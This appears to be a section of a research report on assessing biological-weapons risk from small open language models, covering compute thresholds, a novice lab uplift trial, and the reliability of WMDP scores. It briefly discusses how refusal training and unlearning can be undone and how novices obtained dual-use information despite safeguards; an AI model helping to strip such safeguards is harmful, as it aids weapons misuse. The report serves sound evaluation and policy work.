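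The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is also practically out of reach for small models. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach it. Ai2's whole pretraining pool for Olmo 3 holds 9 trillion, so the developer would have to train the model on all of it more than 26 times. Even a 32-billion-parameter model would need 52 trillion tokens. Few developers of such models could ever reach the threshold, so we can't use it to tell which of the models are safe.

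Compute is also becoming a worse guide to ability. OpenAI noted in its framework that progress in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Small models have also improved considerably without getting larger. A small model can also learn from text that a much larger one wrote. The EU's total includes the computation used to generate that text, but this is far less than the computation used to train the larger model.

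Further training also adds little compute. Training a downloaded 32-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens about one technical subject takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.015% of OLMo 2's total, although it could teach the model a lot about that subject. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

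Lawmakers had sensible reasons to use compute as a threshold. Developers can estimate it before training, it's hard to manipulate by much, and it identifies the most capable models reasonably well. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a decent first filter for deciding which few companies regulators should watch most closely. Falling below it gives a fully open project fewer legal duties but doesn't show whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

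### What novices gained in the laboratory

The best public evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a research organisation, ran between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, attempting five tasks that together stood in for a dual-use virology workflow. They received training only in safety and in how to use AI models.

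The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers. The researchers who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a success rate for the model group anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to more than two and a half times it. At the top of that range, about 17% of novices with models would have succeeded, compared with 6.6% without.

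The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial found no significant benefit, but it would probably have missed a moderate one.

The other results mostly lean towards a small benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, people with models were more likely to reach the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how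 few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift. Given the original trial's results, an effect that large is unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

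The models had done very well on written tests. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A small model's high score on a written test doesn't show that it would be much use to a beginner.

### Computer tasks and bad advice

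Novices gain much more when the work stays on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biology problems, some taking up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

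One explanation for what went wrong in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing the work and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another, which they report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a policy research institute, they reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

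One task began with a planning step on the computer, where participants had to choose the right materials and method. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who got that far as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 people took a workable combination into the laboratory, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, a much higher rate than the overall result suggests. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice at this step, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

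Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity experts rely too much on laboratory inexperience to protect the public, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. Their argument draws on laboratory scientists' experience and hasn't been tested in a trial. No laboratory trial of this size with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet, so it isn't clear how much more a beginner would gain today.

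### What the null result means for weaker models

The trial supports the argument from size. If the best models of mid-2025 raised novices' success by less than a factor of about 2.6, and probably by much less, a clearly weaker model should do no better in the same setting. A model that gives more wrong answers would probably waste more of a beginner's time. This argument is close to decisive for Pythia-12B or SmolLM3, at least for novices working in a laboratory with the model as released.

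The evidence from the 2025 models is weaker for a 32-billion-parameter model that can reason, because parameter count can't establish that the smaller model is worse at the relevant task. The step where the 2025 models fell short was a planning problem with checkable answers, and reasoning models have improved quickly at such problems. A later small model might avoid some of the mistakes that a much larger one made in 2025, even though it remembers fewer facts.

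The trial also tested only beginners, and someone with a biology degree might ask better questions and spot bad answers. Participants used the models as the companies supplied them, but someone who downloads a fully open model can train it further or connect it to other tools. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that a model could help or hinder. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

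### Which threshold fits which question

Compute is the relevant measure for determining a project's legal duties. In the EU, the developer of a model the size of OLMo must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and must also prepare technical documentation if the model doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption. California's SB 53 doesn't apply to a model that size.

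To test whether a model is too small to be hazardous, the project needs a capability threshold. The lower thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the natural choice, because they concern the individuals and small groups that hazard filtering is meant to stop. A cautious project could use Google DeepMind's newer, stricter threshold for significant harm. Because users can undo refusal training, the project should test the model without it.

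Most small projects could not afford to run a trial like Active Site's, but they can use its result if they show that their model does clearly worse than the mid-2025 models did on the same kinds of biology problem, ideally including planning problems like the one the participants struggled with. The WMDP test is much cheaper, and can help if the project knows what a given score means. The comparison would support a claim about novices in a laboratory, but it would be much weaker evidence about experienced users or computer-based work, where Zhang's results suggest that models already help a great deal.

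## Reading a hazardous-knowledge score

A small project measuring how much weapons-related science its model has absorbed will probably start with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a widely used public multiple-choice test that costs very little to run. But testers have measured the same 7-billion-parameter model at 45%, 48%, 56% and 66%, depending on which questions they used and how they asked them, so a single score means little without those details.

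### What is in the test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

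Publishing a test of actual weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that comes before the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. They removed questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. A perfect score therefore shows that a model knows a lot of specialised science, much of it from open-access papers, but not that it could guide someone through making a weapon.

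The team also checked whether the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. They gave two open-weight models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Each model did about as well on these as on the public questions. After unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a subject from a finished model, the scores on both sets fell together. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in, but it covers only two models. The private questions also came out of the same writing process, so they may share the public set's weaknesses.

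The test has changed since its release. The original breakdown by topic adds up to 4,157 questions, 489 more than the current version has. According to the project's notes, as reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the team fixed a problem with the order of the answer options in the cybersecurity part in March 2024. In April it removed some cybersecurity questions because they were too long and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse. Scores from early 2024 may therefore come from a somewhat different version of the test.

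The three subjects also differ a lot in difficulty. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 81.6% on biology, 59.7% on chemistry and 51.8% on cybersecurity. More than half of the questions are on cybersecurity, so the overall score mostly reflects the subject on which models do worst. The evidence on uplift and most of the worry about small models concern biology, which makes up only 35% of the questions.

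### Guessing without the question

Test writers tend to make the correct option longer and more carefully worded than the wrong ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, found that always choosing the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions.

Three language models then took the test with only the four options and not the question. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 probably hadn't memorised the test, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

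All three models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.8%) correctly in this way. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20 questions, or one in 64. O'Brien and colleagues call these 405 items shortcut questions.

The problem probably extends beyond biology. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes a small check on the cybersecurity part, using an 8-billion-parameter model that had been through unlearning. An attack meant to restore the erased knowledge raised the model's accuracy on 21 questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those questions, compared with 14% of the other seven. With only 28 questions, this is weak evidence.

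A little algebra shows how much shortcuts can matter. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions, guesses the rest, and gets a fraction g of its guesses right. Its score a is then

a = k + (1 − k) × g

which rearranges to

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

O'Brien and colleagues measured the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct at 66.4% on the biology questions. If its guesses succeed 25% of the time, it knows about 55% of the answers. If it guesses as well as the longest-answer rule, it knows only about 38%. (This assumes that the questions it doesn't know are as easy to guess as the others, which is unlikely to be exactly true.)

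Knowing the field seems to help a model guess, though, by letting it recognise which of four statements sounds true even without the question. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with dual-use biology removed. With the questions visible again, the first got 73.3% of the shortcut questions right and the second only 49.1%. If a preference for long answers were all it took to get those questions right, the two models should have scored about the same.

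### The robust subset and the cloze version

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 shortcut questions, which leaves a robust subset of 868. Calculating from their figures, the three models would score about 34% (Llama 3.3), 29% (Llama 4 Scout) and 27% (OLMo 2 32B) on this subset if shown only the answer options. These scores are much closer to the 25% expected from blind guessing, but they make the subset look somewhat more robust than it is, because the same three models were used to choose which questions to drop. A different model may still be able to use shortcuts in the remaining questions.

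The cloze version hides the options. The tester gives the model the question and measures how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation, one at a time. Longer answers are less probable simply because they contain more tokens, so the tester takes an average:

score of an answer = (1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i, given everything before it. The answer with the highest average counts as the model's choice. Chance is still 25%, but the model can't compare the options or pick one because it looks more careful than the others. Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 of these and dropped them, which left 1,076 questions.

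The cloze version may be too strict. A model that has learned a fact but would phrase it differently can assign a low probability to the official wording, since the prompt doesn't specify the wording. The robust subset probably overstates a model's knowledge a little and the cloze version understates it, so it's best to have both.

The biology figures for OLMo 2 7B Instruct come from O'Brien and colleagues. The figure for all three subjects comes from Ettinger and colleagues, who tested the same model for comparison with Olmo 3.

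| Version of the test | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, shortcut questions only | 405 | 87.7% |
| Biology, all questions | 1,273 | 66.4% |
| Biology, robust subset | 868 | 56.5% |
| Biology, cloze version | 1,076 | 45.4% |
| All three subjects, sampled | 734 | 48.4% |

On the robust subset, the guessing formula with blind guessing gives a k of about 42%. This is fairly close to the 38% from assuming longest-answer guessing on the full set, and well below the 55% from a naive reading.

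Other models show a gap similar to OLMo's. O'Brien and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and all of them did much worse on the robust subset and the cloze version than on the full biology set. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the largest drop from the full set to the cloze version, from 72.4% to 46.3%.

### How the Olmo 3 report prints its scores

Ettinger and colleagues list WMDP in a table of safety tests, alongside measures of how often a model refuses harmful requests. They want higher numbers to mean safer models throughout the table, so for WMDP they report the error rate. The entry for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct is 33.5, which means the model answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. A reader who mistakes 33.5 for the accuracy will think the model barely beats the 25% expected from blind guessing, which would appear in this table as 75.

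They also used only a fifth of the test, 734 questions spread over the three subjects. If the sample kept the original proportions, it had about 255 biology questions, 82 chemistry questions and 397 cybersecurity questions. Any sample gives a slightly different score from the whole, and the usual formula for the standard error estimates the size of the difference, with p for the share of correct answers and n for the number of questions:

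standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.665 × 0.335/734) ≈ 0.017

The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 66.5% plus or minus 3.4 points. The margin shrinks to about 3 points if the aim is only to estimate the model's score on the full 3,668 questions, because the sample already includes a fifth of them. Ettinger and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the randomness from the model's answers but not from the choice of questions if all three runs used the same sample.

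Small differences between models are therefore mostly noise. Olmo 3.1 32B Think has an error rate of 32.7, against 33.5 for the Instruct version, but this gap doesn't show that the Think version knows more.

The overall score also doesn't show how the model did on each subject. If Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct got 60% on chemistry, for example, an overall score of 66.5% could mean 55% on cybersecurity and 87% on biology, or 65% on cybersecurity and 71% on biology. Both combinations are plausible, and they would suggest quite different levels of biological risk. Even if Ai2 published the biology score from this sample, its 95% interval would extend nearly 6 points on each side. Running all 1,273 biology questions would take little compute and be far more informative.

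Grading is another source of error. Ettinger and colleagues told the models to reason briefly and then end with a fixed sentence naming one letter. A program searched for that sentence, and they counted an answer as correct only if the format was right and the choice unambiguous. A model that knows the answer but words its conclusion differently gets no credit, and neither does one that refuses. The accuracy figures in this table therefore don't distinguish refusal from ignorance, and a user who trains the refusals away could get answers to questions that were marked wrong.

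Li and colleagues instead graded whichever of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, so every question produced a valid answer, but the model had no chance to reason first. Weighting GPT-4's three scores by the number of questions gives about 63% overall, slightly less than the 66.5% of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct. This doesn't show that a small open model now has more hazardous scientific knowledge than GPT-4 did, because the two scores come from different methods and the gap is about as large as the sampling error.

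### Harder tests

WMDP is no longer hard for the strongest models. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 through eight biology tests, ten times each. Several matched or beat human experts on the WMDP biology questions. Scores on those questions levelled off well below 100%, which Justen attributes partly to mistakes in the questions, so a score in the eighties may be close to the practical maximum.

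The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems, such as those that come up when a laboratory experiment fails. Many of its questions include images, so researchers often use a text-only subset for models that can't process them. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new model from the AI company Reflection, gives expert virologists' score on this subset as 21.1%. That is lower than a blind guesser's score on WMDP, but VCT has a different format. Each question has several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for picking out exactly the true ones, so blind guessing rarely works.

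Justen found that the best score on the text-only subset rose more than fourfold over the study period, and that OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the expert virologists, which would put its score at about 42%. Leading models have since moved further ahead of the experts.

LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks that the nonprofit FutureHouse released in 2024, includes ProtocolQA, which asks test-takers how to fix a mistake in a laboratory procedure. The original questions were multiple-choice. OpenAI rewrote them to require short written answers, so that models can't use the answer options as shortcuts. By OpenAI's measurements, the median expert with a doctorate scored 42% on this version, and the experts' consensus score was 54%. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, scored 43.8%, about level with the median expert. Models therefore have a smaller lead over experts at correcting procedures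 than on the VCT.

Nobody seems to have published VCT or ProtocolQA scores for a Pythia, SmolLM or OLMo model. The gap matters because both tests are closer than WMDP to the practical problems that novices struggled with in Active Site's laboratory trial. A small project could easily fill part of it, since most of the LAB-Bench questions are public. A score far below the experts' would support the argument from size, but a score near theirs would be a serious warning.

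### What a low score shows

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. This is broadly right because the questions are easier than real weapons work and include background that anyone attempting it would need. A model that can't answer them is unlikely to have learned the harder related facts.

But a low score indicates missing knowledge only if the model fails because it doesn't know the answers. The most common other reason is that it can't handle the multiple-choice format. Pythia-12B, for example, scored at chance on MMLU even though it could recall many facts. A chance score on WMDP would be equally weak evidence of what it has memorised, and a cloze score would be better.

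O'Brien and colleagues tested whether unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format was lowering scores. They took two finished models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and trained each further on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Scores on the robust subset rose by only about 2 points, from 43.6% to 45.6% for the unfiltered model and from 33.9% to 35.8% for the filtered one, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score. However, both models had already seen a lot of question-and-answer text, and an older base model might gain much more from the same training.

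Prompting can also raise a score. O'Brien and colleagues showed their models 16 solved examples before each question, as a determined user might. A project that reports a low score should try this too.

Unlearning makes low scores especially hard to interpret. Li and colleagues used it to lower a 7-billion-parameter model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, and found the knowledge hard to recover even by reading the model's internal activity. But when they trained an unlearned model further on cybersecurity text, its cybersecurity score recovered. A model that never learned a subject and one trained to suppress it can score the same, but the knowledge may be much easier to restore in the second, and for released weights that difference matters more than the score.

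Even a model that lacks hazardous knowledge can use facts it is given. A low score is therefore evidence about what the weights contain, not about how the model performs with a search engine or a stack of papers.

### What a high score shows

A high score is much weaker evidence of danger than a low score is of safety. Li and colleagues point out that a model may have the facts without being able to reason through the sequence of steps a weapon requires. They add that a model could have memorised the relevant papers, since many of the biology questions come from open-access articles that are probably in the training data. A model that picks the right option from four may also not produce the same fact when someone needs it.

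Models may also have memorised the questions, which have been public since March 2024. Developers try to keep test questions out of their training data, but their tools catch mostly near-exact copies. The Reflection Team, for example, breaks each text into overlapping pieces of seven characters and compares the sets of pieces:

similarity = pieces that both texts share / pieces that appear in either

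The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a filter that excludes any training sample with a similarity of 0.8 or more to a test question, but acknowledges that it can miss paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents. Fully open models have an advantage here because anyone can search their training text for the questions.

Active Site's trial is still the best evidence that models can do far better on written tests than at giving practical help, and a 7-billion-parameter model that scores 66% on WMDP biology gives much less reason for alarm than the models in that trial did. The gap between scores and usefulness is probably smaller for biology work done entirely on a computer, where Zhang found large gains for novices, and perhaps for cyberattacks, which need no laboratory.

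Li and colleagues suggest giving a fuller evaluation, such as testing by biosecurity experts, to any model that scores above some level on WMDP. This seems the right use of the score for a small project as well. A high score on the robust subset is a good reason to run ProtocolQA and some planning tasks before release, and low scores on both the robust subset and the cloze version are a fair reason to skip them.

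## How scores change from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters

Scaling the same training recipe from 7 to 32 billion parameters should raise a model's WMDP score by about 10 points, consistent with the argument from size. The recipe matters about as much as size. Several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters score as well as others with 32 or even 70 billion, and the newest OLMo models outscore earlier ones of the same size.

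### WMDP scores by model and size

Ettinger and colleagues made the widest comparison, giving Olmo 3 and about twenty other models a 734-question sample of WMDP with the same instructions. They did not use the test to develop or tune Olmo 3. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, converted from their error rates (B stands for billion parameters).

| Family | Fully open | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain |
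|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 Instruct | Yes | 48.4 (7B) | 57.4 (32B) | 9.0 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (3.1 at 32B) | Yes | 54.5 (7B) | 66.5 (32B) | 12.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think (3.1 at 32B) | Yes | 57.3 (7B) | 67.3 (32B) | 10.0 |
| Apertus Instruct | Yes | 51.5 (8B) | 55.8 (70B) | 4.3 |
| K2-V2 Instruct | Yes | – | 64.4 (70B) | – |
| Qwen 2.5 | No | 58.7 (7B) | 67.2 (32B) | 8.5 |
| Qwen 3, thinking off | No | 64.2 (8B) | 71.4 (32B) | 7.2 |
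| Qwen 3, thinking on | No | 65.1 (8B) | 76.0 (32B) | 10.9 |
| Gemma 2 | No | – | 59.1 (27B) | – |
| Gemma 3 | No | – | 61.6 (27B) | – |

All seven model families with two sizes score higher at the larger size. With a sample this small, chance can produce a gap of about 5 points between two models, and only the Apertus gain is small enough to be noise. That is surprising because Apertus also has the largest increase in size.

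The OLMo gains are close to what a direct test of memory would predict. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions, from common knowledge to very obscure facts. (This is a different Li from the lead author of the WMDP paper.) Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Going from 7 to 32 billion should therefore add

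15.9 × log₁₀(32/7) ≈ 10.5 points

The three OLMo families gained 9, 10 and 12 points. The tests differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that a larger model in the same family scores higher mainly because it stores more information.

Between families, however, a smaller model can match or beat a much larger one. Olmo 3 Think 7B (57.3%) ties with OLMo 2 32B (57.4%), which has more than four times as many parameters. It also scores 1.5 points above Apertus 70B, a model ten times its size, though that gap is too small to mean much. Qwen 3 8B with thinking on has a clearer lead, beating Apertus 70B by 9.3 points and OLMo 2 32B by 7.7. It also scores at least as well as both Gemma models and K2-V2 70B.

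### Could refusals or answer format explain it?

Refused and badly formatted answers count as wrong, so either could explain a low score.

Refusals seem to have little effect on the scores. The questions read like exam questions, and few models refuse to answer them. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for four open-weight models on the biology and chemistry questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other three models refused none.

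Olmo 3 allows a more direct check of whether refusals lower WMDP scores. After releasing the first 32-billion-parameter Think model, Ettinger and colleagues continued its reinforcement learning for another 21 days to produce version 3.1. On one safety test, the model's refusal rate for harmful trick requests rose from 25.6% to 71.7%. If refusals were lowering its WMDP score, that score should have fallen, but it rose from 65.2% to 67.3%.

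K2-V2 complied with only 5.7% of a set of harmless requests that resemble attempts to get around a model's safeguards, while most of the other models complied with more than 90%. It may well have refused some WMDP questions too, so its score of 64.4% is best treated as a minimum.

Answer format is a bigger problem. Two of the models that Ettinger and colleagues tested, OpenThinker3 7B and OpenReasoning-Nemotron 7B, were made by other developers, who trained Qwen 2.5 7B further on worked reasoning. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 58.7%, OpenThinker3 scored 54.5% and OpenReasoning-Nemotron scored 48.2%. The two further-trained models refused almost nothing on the safety tests, so refusals probably don't explain their lower scores. Either the extra training made them forget some science or it made them worse at ending with the required sentence. Meta found that its own model and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes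 gave badly formatted multiple-choice answers, so it used another language model to extract the intended answers. Ettinger and colleagues extracted answers with fixed patterns instead, so differences of several points between families could come from formatting.

Base models avoid both problems, because they have had no refusal training and testers can score them on which answer option they find most probable. Ettinger and colleagues combined five multiple-choice tests of science and medicine into one score for base models. Qwen 3 8B got 78.8% on it. The fully open models with 32 or 70 billion parameters got between 70.0% (Apertus) and 75.9% (Marin, from Stanford). An 8-billion-parameter model therefore beat all of them on a test where neither refusals nor formatting could have helped it. (One family even reverses the usual order: Gaperon's 24-billion-parameter model scored below its 8-billion-parameter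 one.)

The same check weakens the claim about Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 70B. Olmo's 7B base model scored 66.4% on the science tests, 3.6 points below Apertus 70B. Olmo 3 7B's tie with Apertus 70B on WMDP is probably partly due to better post-training, or to Apertus losing marks on format.

Model size matters more when questions come without answer options. Ettinger and colleagues also tested the base models on Jeopardy quiz questions, which they had to answer from memory. Qwen 3 8B, which had beaten every large fully open model at multiple choice, got 65.1%, at least 10 points below every fully open model with 32 or 70 billion parameters. *From Small to Large* (2026) found the same pattern in medicine. It compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers, and the larger ones led by an average of 8.7 points with answer options and 13.4 points without them. WMDP is a multiple-choice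 test, so it probably understates the gap between small and large models in what they can recall unprompted.

### Pythia and SmolLM

Nobody seems to have published a WMDP score for a Pythia or SmolLM model. The nearest substitute for Pythia is the unfiltered baseline that O'Brien and colleagues trained for their filtering study. It has the same design and size as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, but different training data. The next table shows their results on the biology questions only, from their own testing setup, so these scores are not comparable with the ones above.

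| Model | All biology questions | Robust subset | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' baseline, 6.9B (Pythia design) | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 61.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 67.3 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6 | 61.4 | 49.8 |

The baseline came last on the full set and the robust subset. O'Brien and colleagues had expected this, because they trained it on far fewer tokens than the others and did almost no tuning. Gemma 3, with little more than half as many parameters, beat it by 8 points on the full set and 9 on the robust subset. The two models tied on the cloze version, so Gemma 3 seems better at recognising right answers but no better at producing them.

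Pythia probably falls below the baseline, since even its largest model scored at chance on MMLU. Larger Pythia models did much better than smaller ones on simpler tasks, though. Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose with every increase in size, from 21% at 70 million parameters to 68% at 12 billion.

SmolLM3's score is harder to estimate. With 3 billion parameters, it is closest in size to Gemma 3 4B, so it could plausibly score around 60% on the full biology set, but that is a guess. Careful data selection can considerably improve a very small model, as SmolLM3's predecessor shows. Ben Allal and colleagues report that SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, beat Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen2.5-1.5B by nearly 6 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that they had not monitored during training. Hugging Face could resolve the uncertainty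 by running WMDP on SmolLM3.

### Why scores rose without more parameters

The amount of training text explains much of the difference between the oldest and newest models. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Olmo 3 on nearly 6 trillion, about 19 times as many. *OLMES* (2024) compares base models of about 7 billion parameters on ten general tests. Pythia averaged 59.1%, the first OLMo 65.3%, the July 2024 update of OLMo 75.6%, and DCLM-7B, from a data curation project, 79.1%. These averages span 20 points, although the models came out little more than a year apart.

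More training tokens may also explain part of Qwen 3's lead. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 32B on about six times as many tokens as Ai2 used for Olmo 3 32B, and the Qwen model scored 8.7 points higher on WMDP with thinking on. But Alibaba hasn't published the training data, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of its size from the effect of its content.

The Instruct version of Olmo 3 scored higher than OLMo 2 by 9.1 points at 32 billion parameters and 6.1 points at 7 billion. More training tokens can't explain the gain at 32 billion, because OLMo 2 32B trained on 6.6 trillion tokens and Olmo 3 on 5.7 trillion.

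Scientific papers may be one cause. Academic PDFs make up 805 billion tokens, or 13.6%, of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, while scientific papers made up about 2% of Ai2's original Dolma dataset. Ai2 also chose the proportions of its data by experiment. Ettinger and colleagues trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mix, and measured how well each one predicted the answers to a set of test questions. They used the results to estimate how other mixes would do, then searched for the best one. A method like this will increase the share of technical text whenever technical knowledge improves test scores.

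Ettinger and colleagues chose development tests that prioritized science, medical and laboratory knowledge, mathematics and code. These included ProtocolQA and another LAB-Bench test, DBQA, which covers looking things up in biology databases. A safety team would run ProtocolQA to find out whether a model is becoming dangerous, but Ettinger and colleagues were aiming for a high score, as developers of any model meant to help scientists would.

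Even so, the base models don't seem to have learned much more medicine from the papers. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 62.2% in OLMo 2 to 53.8% in Olmo 3, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 43.8% to 41.8%. Jeopardy scores also fell at both sizes. One reason may be that a paper usually states its findings only once. Li found that models recognised computer scientists far more often if their work had spread through tutorials, documentation and news coverage, and suggests that models memorise less from research than from web text about it.

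Scores did improve in other subjects. They rose by about 6 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU at both sizes, and the 32-billion-parameter model's average on coding tests nearly doubled, from 20.5% to 39.7%. More than half of the WMDP questions are about cybersecurity, so better computing knowledge could account for most of the WMDP gain, with little change in biology. Ettinger and colleagues report only the combined WMDP score, so the published results can't confirm this. If this explanation is right, the rise in WMDP scores from OLMo 2 to Olmo 3 is much less worrying for biological weapons than it looks.

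Post-training also raised scores, though it adds few new facts. The 32-billion-parameter Think model scored 59.8% after training on example conversations, 65.1% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 67.3% in its final version. Its refusal rate barely changed between the first two scores. The model most likely became better at using what it already knew, or at giving its answer in the right form.

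Long reasoning before each answer does little on this test, though it helped a lot in mathematics. Thinking raised Qwen 3's score by 0.9 points at 8 billion parameters and 4.6 at 32 billion. It lowered the score of Qwen 3 VL, a version that also handles images, by 3.1 and 5.5 points. Olmo 3's Think models beat its Instruct models by 2.8 and 0.8 points. The average of these six differences is about 0.1 points. The comparison slightly understates the value of reasoning, since the instructions asked every model to reason briefly. Results were similar on Li's factual test, where thinking added about 2 points overall and nothing on the most obscure questions.

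### How fast small models catch up

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tried to measure this kind of progress. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach the same test scores, divided by the number the model really has. A model with 7 billion parameters that performs like a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The best density available at time t follows roughly

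ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B

where ρ_max is that best density and A and B are constants. Density then doubles every (ln 2)/A. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the fit used 29 open base models and gave a doubling time of about 3.3 months.

At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model would match a 32-billion-parameter one after log₂(32/7), or about 2.2, doublings, which take a little over seven months. Olmo 3 Think 7B matched OLMo 2 32B on WMDP about eight months after the larger model came out. The two intervals are close, but this is only one pair of models from a single developer.

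Li argues that the densing law holds for skills such as reasoning and following instructions but fails for facts. A better training method can teach a model to do arithmetic with fewer parameters, but a model can't work out the year a particular bridge opened, so it has to store it. Li compared 100 open-weight models released at different times and estimated how factual accuracy changed over time, controlling for size. Accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the densing law predicted 1.29 points. Over two years, those rates would add about 3 and 31 points respectively.

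This is the best recent evidence for the argument from size, but only as it applies to rare facts. Small models in 2026 seem to store about as much factual knowledge as small models did in 2024. WMDP scores have still risen for models of the same size, probably because the scores also depend on recognition, general technical ability and good answer-writing.

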